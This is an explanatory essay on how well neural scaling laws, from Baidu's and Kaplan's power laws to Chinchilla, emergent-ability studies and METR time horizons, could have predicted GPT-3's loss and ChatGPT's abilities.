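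Baidu's researchers soon used the curves for forecasting. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) estimated what it would take to cut the loss of word models from 3.37 to 2.48 per word, close to an estimated limit for English. It would require 100 times the data, or 77 billion words, and a model with 23.8 billion parameters. A single chip would need about 84 years for one pass through that text. For models that predict one character at a time, they projected 146 billion parameters and 9,600 years per pass. They still treated this as an engineering problem, and sketched how 2,048 chips could complete a pass in about a week with a slimmed-down word model.

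They expected models to reach "100s of billions of parameters", and GPT-3 had 175 billion. But they had the wrong type of network in mind, and urged chip designers to build for recurrent networks, an older type.

### Two more sets of measurements in 2019

The GPT-2 paper described four transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on the same 40 gigabytes of text. Radford and colleagues tuned each model's training by hand and tested it on datasets it had not trained on. On the Penn Treebank, a small dataset long used for such tests, perplexity fell from 65.9 for the smallest model to 47.3, 40.3 and then 35.8 for the largest.

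They did not fit a curve to these numbers, but a reader could have done so in February 2019. The corresponding losses follow a power law in model size with an exponent of about 0.06. Extending it to 175 billion parameters gives a perplexity of about 14, though four points are a weak basis for a hundredfold extrapolation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported an actual perplexity of 20.5. The forecast implied a 26% fall in loss from GPT-2, and the actual fall was 16%. This reader would have correctly expected a large improvement but overestimated it.

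That September, a group mostly at MIT tested extrapolation directly. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together, on six sets of images and three of text. Away from the smallest scales, where models do little better than guessing, their formula for the error came down to:

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

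In this formula, n is the amount of data and m is the number of parameters. The first term shrinks as the data grows, the second shrinks as the model grows, and the last term, c, is constant. The researchers fitted the formula using only models with up to 1/16 of the full number of parameters, trained on up to 1/8 of the data, and then predicted the results for all larger combinations. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5% on a large image dataset and 0.5% on Wikipedia text.

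This is the right kind of test because the formula had to predict results that weren't used to fit it. The test showed that extrapolation could work over one order of magnitude, but at sizes well below those relevant to the jump from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The largest language model had 41 million parameters, about a third as many as the smallest GPT-2.

### The Kaplan power law

OpenAI's own study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, appeared in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They left the parameters that store the vocabulary out of these counts, which made the trends cleaner. They also varied the depth and width of the networks and how much text the model processed between updates.

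The shape of the network hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent if the number of parameters stayed the same. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and each had its own power law when the other two were plentiful. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. For compute, the law was:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the average loss per token on web text that the model did not train on. C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming the developer picks the best model size and trains it efficiently. C₀ is a fitted constant, 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, the compute at which the formula would give a loss of 1. Its value depends on how the text is divided into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.050, sets how fast the loss falls as compute increases.

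GPT-3 used about 200 times as much compute as GPT-2. C₀ cancels out when we compare the two:

L(GPT-3) / L(GPT-2) = 200^(−0.050) ≈ 0.77

So the law predicts that the loss will fall by 23%, from about 2.30 to 1.76, and that perplexity will fall from about 10 to a little under 6.

Other reasonable assumptions give a similar fall in loss. Kaplan and colleagues recommended an exponent of 0.050 for predictions, but they also reported 0.057 for runs that all used the same batch size, which gives a 26% fall. If the estimate of GPT-2's compute is wrong by a factor of three, the fall could be anywhere from 19% to 27%. *GPT-4 Predictions* uses a different formula, and its losses of 2.58 and 2.00 amount to a 22% fall.

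### The part of the loss that cannot be removed

The compute law can't hold forever. It predicts that loss approaches zero as compute grows, but nobody can reliably guess the next word after "My sister's name is". Earlier words don't fully determine later ones, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Researchers call this loss irreducible, and it is the constant c in the formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues used. Kaplan's law has no such term because the models' losses were still far enough above the irreducible loss that a simple power law fitted well.

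Kaplan and colleagues said that the trend must eventually level off, and tried to estimate where. Under their compute law, loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.050). But their recipe puts most extra compute into larger models and increases the amount of text slowly, so under their data law loss can fall only as about C^(−0.03). The two predictions cross near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, at a loss of about 1.7, and one of the laws has to fail before that point. Kaplan and colleagues thought 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss, though the position of the crossing was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

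The study that best predicted GPT-3's loss also suggested that the trend might end at only three times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3.5 probably used about 30,000, roughly eight times as much.

The improvement looks larger when measured against the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. If the floor is about 1.7, a loss of 2.58 is 0.88 above it, and GPT-3's loss of 2.00 is 0.30 above it. GPT-3 would then have removed about two-thirds of the avoidable error, although its total loss was only 22% lower.

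### Why 23% says nothing direct about essays or code

The loss is an average over every token in a large collection of web pages, so a comma counts as much as the most important word in a sentence. A 23% fall might come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from large gains on a few kinds of text. Code is a small share of most web text, so even large gains there would barely lower the average.

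Writing an essay also differs from the test that produces the loss, in which the model always predicts the next token of text that a person wrote. When it writes an essay, the model has to continue from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. Predicting text well also differs from writing well. If people often make a certain mistake in their code, a model with a low loss should predict that mistake.

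How large the 23% drop seems depends on the units. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a drop from 2.30 to 1.76 nats per token multiplies the probability the model assigns to the real text by about 10²³. That sounds far more impressive than 23%, but it is the same result, and we can't infer from either number whether the model can write a sonnet.

Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which looks smooth in total but doesn't show which inventions contributed to it. They left it to later work to check whether lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks.

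### GPT-3's loss

The GPT-3 paper tested the compute law well beyond the range of the original experiments. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and plotted their losses along with those of six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with "only a slight (if any) departure". OpenAI had also changed the training text to mostly filtered pages from Common Crawl, so the experiment tested the law on different data as well as at a larger scale.

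Readers could accept the curve and still be pessimistic, because its exponent is only 0.050. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.050), or about a million, times as much compute. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), which came out two months after the GPT-3 paper, extrapolated the compute, money and carbon emissions that deep learning would need to reach various benchmark targets. It concluded that the field would not reach them on current trends and would need methods that use less compute. Garfinkel had made a similar argument about diminishing returns in early 2019, without a measured curve. The experiments supported his view that progress slows as compute grows, but they could not show how useful a small reduction in loss would be.

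At a workshop on GPT-3, described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant said that the regular growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several participants expected this growth to continue in much larger models.

### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Under Kaplan's recipe, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Most developers followed this pattern, training models of 175 billion to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each.

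In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was the wrong way to split compute between model size and text. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways: by taking the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, by comparing models of different sizes at nine fixed levels of compute, and by fitting a formula to all the results. All three methods showed that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be roughly 3.2 times as large. That works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two.

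Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually, so that a model makes its finest adjustments at the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and took its results for shorter training from partway through, before those fine adjustments. This made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it is. As a result, the team overestimated the best amount of text for small amounts of computation and underestimated how quickly it grows as computation increases. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small, and the best model size grows more slowly at larger scales.

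To test the new recipe, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher, so its loss was about 4% lower. Some of the test text may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set, so the real gain could be smaller. Chinchilla also did better on nearly all of the other tests.

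Later work has mostly supported growing parameters and training tokens equally, although *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, notes a finding that higher-quality text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now often deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run.

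The mistake about how to split compute between model size and training data would hardly have affected a 2020 forecast of GPT-3's loss. Kaplan's compute law described the loss OpenAI got by training in roughly its usual way, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 the same way. Extra compute lowered the loss by 23%, and a better split might have lowered it by a few percent more.

Kaplan's recipe would have been more misleading about what came next. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2020 had correctly guessed that the model under ChatGPT would use eight times GPT-3's compute. Kaplan's recipe gives that model about 800 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, while the corrected recipe gives about 150 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The larger model would cost about five times as much to run per word, so the forecaster might have concluded that nobody could afford to offer it to the public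 for free. They would also have badly underestimated how much text developers would want.

The mistake also made Kaplan's predicted limit look closer than it was. If text grows with the square root of compute, the loss can fall as C^(−0.048) under the data law, almost as fast as the compute law predicts. The two lines then barely approach each other, and the crossing just beyond GPT-3 mostly disappears. In 2020, that crossing was a reasonable but mistaken basis for expecting progress to stall before ChatGPT.

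Researchers could have found the mistake sooner. The formula in Hoffmann's third method has the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2019, and they had pointed out that researchers could use it to find the mix of data and model size that reaches a given error with the least compute. But nobody published a careful fit at the relevant scale until 2022.

### A regularity without an explanation

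In 2019, nobody knew why the loss followed power laws. Existing theories mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues had measured values between 0.07 and 0.35, with the lowest for language. Four times the data would halve the error at an exponent of 0.5, but reduce it by only about 9% at 0.07. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that this made it hard to tell when to trust the laws.

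Theories to explain the power laws came after the experiments that found them. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes work that explained the power-law shape but not the floor in the error. Other researchers have suggested that language contains many separate things to learn, a few common and most rare, and that models learn them in order of frequency. But some experiments have found power laws even in artificial data without any such pattern.

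*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculated an exponent for language from the text itself. The calculation started from two measurements. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). Each extra token of context also helps a little less in predicting the next one, and the avoidable uncertainty that remains after n tokens of context falls as n^(−γ).

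A model that has seen P tokens can detect a link only if it stands out from chance variation, which shrinks as 1/√P. More text therefore lets the model use words from further back, up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting that distance into the second relationship gives the scaling law:

L − L∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

L∞ is the irreducible loss. No term on the right-hand side is fitted to the loss curve, although in practice the researchers had to train models to measure γ. The predicted slopes closely matched the measured slopes for small GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia.

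Cagnetta and colleagues say that no earlier theory could predict these exponents for a modern language model trained on real text. Their own theory covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance, so it doesn't explain Kaplan's law for compute. It also assumes that the model quickly learns everything it can from its usable context, which they expect to be false for simpler kinds of network. The curve that best predicted GPT-3 therefore still has no full explanation. In 2020 the case for extending it was simply that it had held over eight orders of magnitude of compute without any sign of bending.

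### How far GPT-3 lay outside the measured range

| Study | Date | Language model sizes (parameters) | Training text | GPT-3's size relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | December 2017 | adjusted to suit the text | up to about 300 million words | not comparable |
| Radford and colleagues | February 2019 | 117 million to 1.5 billion | fixed at 40 GB | about 115 times |
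| Rosenfeld and colleagues | September 2019 | about 5,000 to 41 million | about 28,000 to 100 million words | about 4,300 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | January 2020 | 768 to 1.5 billion | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | about 115 times |

The gap in compute was a little wider. Kaplan's standard training run processed 131 billion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for the largest model, and GPT-3 used about 270 times as much. Other models had already filled part of the gap in size. Brown and colleagues list transformers with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters that came out after GPT-2, each better than the last. These were not controlled experiments, but they meant that GPT-3 was only ten times larger than any earlier model.

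A reader in February 2019 had Baidu's power law for data and the four GPT-2 models. These were enough to predict that the loss would keep falling, and roughly by how much. Baidu's exponent, applied to the 30-fold increase from GPT-2's 10 billion tokens to GPT-3's 300 billion, gives a fall of about 20%. This is close to the actual fall partly by luck, since Baidu used different networks and counted words instead of tokens. The reader would also have had to guess how much text OpenAI would use. The power law for compute, which connects most directly to budgets, was not public until eleven months later.

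By mid-2020, the compute law had held when extended by more than two orders of magnitude. GPT-3.5 used perhaps eight times as much compute as GPT-3, which is less than one further order of magnitude. Under Kaplan's law, that increase lowers the loss by another 10%.

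## Tests of whether abilities could be extrapolated

To predict abilities from predicted loss, researchers had to find a relationship between loss and performance on tasks, then check that it held for models they hadn't used to find it.

Before ChatGPT, the clearest attempt to extrapolate abilities was accurate for average scores. Individual abilities were harder to predict, especially ones that small models lacked altogether.

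### GPT-3's scores against its loss

The GPT-3 paper gave benchmark scores for all eight sizes of the model. In late 2020, Lukas Finnveden used these scores in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* to project how larger models would do.

He first put the benchmarks on a common scale. Raw percentages are hard to compare, because guessing gets half the answers right on a two-option test and almost none on a page of sums. He rescaled each score like this:

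normalized score = (score − chance score) / (maximum score − chance score)

Suppose a model gets 60% on a four-option test where random guessing gets 25% and the best achievable score is 95%. Its normalized score is (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%. He partly guessed the best achievable scores, setting them about 5% above the human score where the GPT-3 paper reported one and picking a somewhat arbitrary number for translation.

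Finnveden then plotted the scores against loss instead of model size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed by Kaplan's recipe. That made the small models unusually good for their size, so a trend based on size would have understated the benefit of scaling. Plotting against loss avoids this problem if two models with the same loss do equally well on tasks, however they reached that loss. Finnveden stated this as his crucial assumption.

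How sudden the progress looked also depended on how he averaged the benchmarks. When he weighted every benchmark equally, progress appeared to speed up sharply at GPT-3. Much of that acceleration went away when he weighted each of the 11 categories equally, because arithmetic, which improved very suddenly, had ten benchmarks, compared with about four and a half for the typical category.

Most categories improved at similar rates and in nearly straight lines. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote specifically to fool language models. On arithmetic and unscrambling, scores stayed flat across the small models and then rose very fast across the larger ones. On ANLI, only the full-size GPT-3 had begun to improve. He suspected that arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks with a trick to them, so a model that learns the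 trick soon gets most answers right.

To extrapolate, he fitted both straight lines and S-curves. The S-curve has this form:

normalized score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x increases as the logarithm of the loss falls, x₀ is the point where the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. An S-curve suits these scores because they can't go below chance for long or above the maximum. But it is hard to tell from noisy data in the lower half of the curve when it will bend. Finnveden expected the lines to overestimate scores above about 90%, and the S-curves to slightly underestimate them before that.

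He concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least a thousand times more compute, costing around $1 billion. He thought a model that good could easily handle customer service, personal-assistant work and research help, including summarizing papers and writing routine code. People did come to use ChatGPT in these ways, but it needed perhaps only eight times GPT-3's compute. He added that, with enough engineering work, fine-tuning could automate some of these tasks at existing model sizes. A reader who missed that remark could have trusted a good forecast of test scores and still expected a useful assistant several years too late.

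### How PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 compared

In April 2022, Google published results for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. These figures imply about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, almost the same as the outside estimate for GPT-3.5. PaLM is therefore a good test of what someone could have predicted in 2020 about a model on ChatGPT's scale. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM's scores to his graph without refitting the S-curves, which were fitted only to GPT-3's results.

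In May 2023 he added two more models, PaLM-2 and GPT-4.

| Model | Above the curve | Close to the curve | Below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests | common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension, ANLI | missing words and story endings, factual questions, working out what a pronoun refers to |
| PaLM-2 | much the same as PaLM | much the same as PaLM | much the same as PaLM |
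| GPT-4 | school science questions | predicting how everyday events continue | working out what a pronoun refers to, reading questions that need arithmetic |

PaLM's average was right on the trend. Finnveden didn't want to rely much on this, because giving every category the same weight was arbitrary. Google also hadn't published PaLM's loss on GPT-3's test text, so he had to infer it from the model's size and data. He had expected two years of better methods to push PaLM above the trend, so this result was, if anything, slightly disappointing.

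The later comparisons are weaker evidence. PaLM-2's position on the graph depended on a size leaked to the press, and OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. By then Finnveden had also refitted the curves to include PaLM and switched to the Chinchilla scaling laws, so the comparisons no longer tested his 2020 forecast. GPT-4's average did fall on the new trend.

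So a forecaster in late 2020 could predict average scores at eight times GPT-3's compute fairly well, at least on tests where models were already improving. But many of these tests use tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, that are very different from what users would ask a chatbot to do.

### Loss and the quality of conversation

Google researchers had already compared loss with a measure closer to a user's experience. In January 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, by Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, introduced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers trained it only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

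Crowd workers chatted with each version of the chatbot about whatever they liked, for at least 14 turns. Workers then judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was meant to catch evasive chatbots. When the researchers built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", judges said that 70% of its replies made sense but none were specific. A chatbot's final score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

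The researchers compared versions of Meena with different sizes, designs and amounts of training. Differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in their scores. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and scored 72%. Filtering its replies and tuning how it chose them raised the score to 79%. People talking to each other scored 86%. Mitsuku, which had won a well-known chatbot contest five times, scored 56%, though the researchers tested its free website version, not the one that competed.

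Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lowering perplexity might be enough to bring a chatbot up to the human score, but they said it was unclear whether scores would keep rising as perplexity fell further.

This result was public in the same month as Kaplan's law. Together, they gave a forecaster in mid-2020 good reason to expect bigger models to be better at conversation. That was a real clue about ChatGPT, and about an improvement ordinary people would notice. But the test covered small talk. In one published conversation, for example, Meena joked that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences". A chatbot could match the human score without being able to write a letter or an essay, or fix a program.

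### Backtests on later models

By 2023, researchers had many more models to work with. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered 36 model sizes from 11 model designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Using a method much like Finnveden's, the researchers calculated each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted an S-curve relating loss to benchmark scores. To backtest the method, they fitted the curve without the lowest-loss models and used it to predict those models' scores.

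Epoch AI tried to predict overall scores on two collections of tests across a tenfold increase in compute. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from history to law. BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points, so if the method predicted 60%, the real score would typically be around 54% or 66%.

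Performance on individual tasks was less predictable. The error was under 10% for more than half of them, but some predictions were badly wrong, especially for tasks scored as multiple choice. Even so, the method did better than using each task's average score as the prediction.

The error also grew with the distance extrapolated. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was perhaps eightfold, which is within the tenfold range, but the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was 200-fold. This backtest therefore supports forecasting ChatGPT from GPT-3 much more than from GPT-2.

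Epoch AI found that the method needs some existing progress to extrapolate from, which was another obstacle for anyone starting from GPT-2. While models score no better than chance, their scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, and many different curves fit a flat line equally well. Forecasters also couldn't have run this particular test in mid-2020, because MMLU came out that September and BIG-Bench in 2022.

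### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Researchers soon collected many examples of scores that stayed flat and then shot up. Ganguli and colleagues described two besides three-digit addition. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, but the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google's program-writing model barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size up to 68 billion parameters, but the share of its programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when Google doubled its size to 138 billion.

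"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also pointed out that developers may not know about an ability until someone happens to try it. Nobody can extrapolate scores for an ability that nobody has thought to test. For example, one company fine-tuned GPT-3 to run a fantasy role-playing game called *AI Dungeon*, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

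In June 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave these jumps a name. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Their list of examples includes these:

| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) | 2.3 × 10²² |
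| Following new instructions, after fine-tuning on other instructions | FLAN | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Solving math word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

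These thresholds all lie between GPT-2's training compute and the estimate for GPT-3.5, so someone who tested GPT-2 on this list in 2019 would have had very little to extrapolate from.

The ability that matters most for ChatGPT is following instructions. Google's researchers found that fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only models trained with around 10²³ FLOP. A developer who tried it on small models could reasonably have given up. These thresholds are not fixed, though. Other researchers soon got the same behavior from smaller models of a different design, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data can also make an ability appear at a smaller scale.

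In the last row, experts guessed wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test, and its developers suggested that the cause might be its basic design, which reads text in only one direction. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM beat chance with the one-directional design and eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

### How harsh scoring can create a jump

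Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, then:

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

average number of wrong steps = L × (1 − p)

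Suppose a task has ten steps, and each model in a series is about ten percentage points more reliable per step than the one before.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes that rise look even more sudden. With 50 questions, the first two models would each most likely score exactly zero. They would seem equally unable to do the task, though the second gets one more step right on every question.

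Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they scored the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became steady improvement. When they still scored whole answers but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. More than 92% of the sudden abilities in a hand-made list for BIG-Bench appeared under two kinds of scoring, both all-or-nothing. They also produced apparently sudden abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

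They did not conclude that sudden abilities never happen, only that some of the published ones are artifacts of measurement.

Wei and colleagues had already found on six BIG-Bench tasks that larger models gave the right answer a higher probability while their scores were still at chance. But they pointed out that they could not use this to predict how large a model had to be for its score to rise.

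### What this settles for a forecaster

Models can improve at a task while still scoring zero on it, so a forecaster should look at a finer measure, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer. By November 2019, all four sizes of GPT-2 were available to download, and anyone could have checked whether the larger ones assigned more probability to the right answers on questions they still got wrong.

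The forecaster then has to convert the finer measure back into something people care about, such as whether a program runs or a sum is exactly right, and this is harder. In the ten-step example, suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get 90% of steps right, and so to finish 35% of the tasks. If it actually gets 85% of steps right, it will finish 20% of the tasks, and if it gets 95% right, it will finish 60%. With an error of only five points per step, the forecaster can't tell whether the model will be of little practical use or fairly useful.

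Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real mistakes aren't independent, so the formula is only approximate. They also said they knew of no research on whether people's judgments of a model have a threshold. This question matters for ChatGPT because if users give up on an assistant that fails a third of the time but rely on one that fails a twentieth of the time, steady technical progress could still cause a sudden rise in demand.

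Some researchers think part of the suddenness is real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, to test models at intermediate points in their training. Accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability of the right choice and the squared error of the model's probabilities, all began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

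If such a threshold exists, a scaling law could help a forecaster estimate when models will reach it. But the forecaster must first know where the threshold is, and the obvious way to find out is to watch a model cross it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks gradual on a finer measure. Forecasters need to know whether weaker models' results give enough warning, however that question is settled.

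### Predicting the jumps from weaker models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) directly tested whether abilities could be extrapolated in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, and a single combined score captured nearly 80% of the variation. Three combined scores, which roughly measured general ability, reasoning and programming, captured about 97%.

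They used the three scores to predict performance on harder tasks:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β · S + α

S ≈ θ log C + ν

E is the error rate on the hard task, S is the set of three scores, and C is training compute. The function σ⁻¹ turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. β and α are specific to the task, while θ and ν are specific to the model family. θ and ν describe how efficiently the family turns compute into ability. Two families can therefore need very different amounts of compute to reach the same S, but the first equation still holds for both.

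The researchers usually fitted the equations to 47 weaker models, none with more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They tried four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The predictions were accurate, and often identified the point where performance would start to rise sharply, even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. Predictions based on training compute alone were much worse, probably because compute is hard to compare across model families.

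Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024, then tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions remained accurate. In a separate test, they accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on multi-step tasks from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

This is strong evidence that many of the jumps follow a regular pattern, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted them in 2020. The method needs dozens of varied models, and in mid-2020 a forecaster had only the eight in the GPT-3 paper and a handful of others. The weak models of 2024 were also strong by earlier standards. So many of them were close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks that the researchers had to cut their compute limit to a quarter to make the test hard enough. In 2020, only the largest GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers reliably.

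### One curve from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5

Another drawback of benchmarks is that few work for both GPT-2 and ChatGPT, because GPT-2 scores nothing on tests hard enough to challenge later models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then fitted this formula to each model's results:

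chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here, t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and σ is an S-curve that equals 50% at zero. The model therefore has a 50% chance of success on a task of length h, which METR calls the model's time horizon. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do, not how long the model works.

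GPT-2's time horizon was 2 seconds, GPT-3's was 9 seconds and GPT-3.5's was 36 seconds. Across all the models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. A forecaster who had GPT-2's and GPT-3's figures in mid-2020 could have assumed exponential growth and predicted a little over 70 seconds for March 2022, METR's date for GPT-3.5. That is about twice the actual figure, which is fairly close for an extrapolation from two data points.

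But no one had those figures when ChatGPT came out, because METR published the measure more than two years later, in March 2025. Its researchers had to write 66 very short tasks to measure models from before 2023. One task, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest models OpenAI still offered, which it advertised as equivalent.

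The start of the curve therefore depends on substitute models and on a different kind of task. Success rates also change abruptly between the short tasks and those longer than a minute. As a check, the researchers excluded the short tasks and extended the 2023 to 2025 trend backwards, and it agreed with the longer trend.

Later updates have mostly not changed these early figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks but did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed a different setup for using tools. With the old figures for those three models, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days. For models since 2023 it was 131 days, so a single steady rate fits somewhat less well than before. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some results. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time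 horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

Even a perfect forecast of this number would have been hard to interpret. ChatGPT could write a passable essay that would take a student an hour, which a time horizon of 36 seconds would not suggest. The measure mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Someone who knew in 2019 that the best model of early 2022 would complete half-minute software tasks half the time would have had little reason to expect the public to want it.

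## How much of the jump came from scale

By January 2022 OpenAI was offering a model that followed written instructions, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed. That November it released ChatGPT, a newer model of the same kind, on a free web page, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Growth in training compute explains very little of this rise in popularity, but much more of the earlier improvement in OpenAI's models, which went from muddling the details of a news story to summarizing it well.

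No single percentage can describe how much of the jump came from scale, because the effects of scale, fine-tuning and free web access depended on each other. With only GPT-2's training compute, ChatGPT would have followed instructions but known very little. Without fine-tuning, it would have had the knowledge to answer many questions but would often have continued them instead. Few people would have tried it without the free web page. Removing any one of the three would have removed most of the result, so shares measured this way would add up to far more than 100%.

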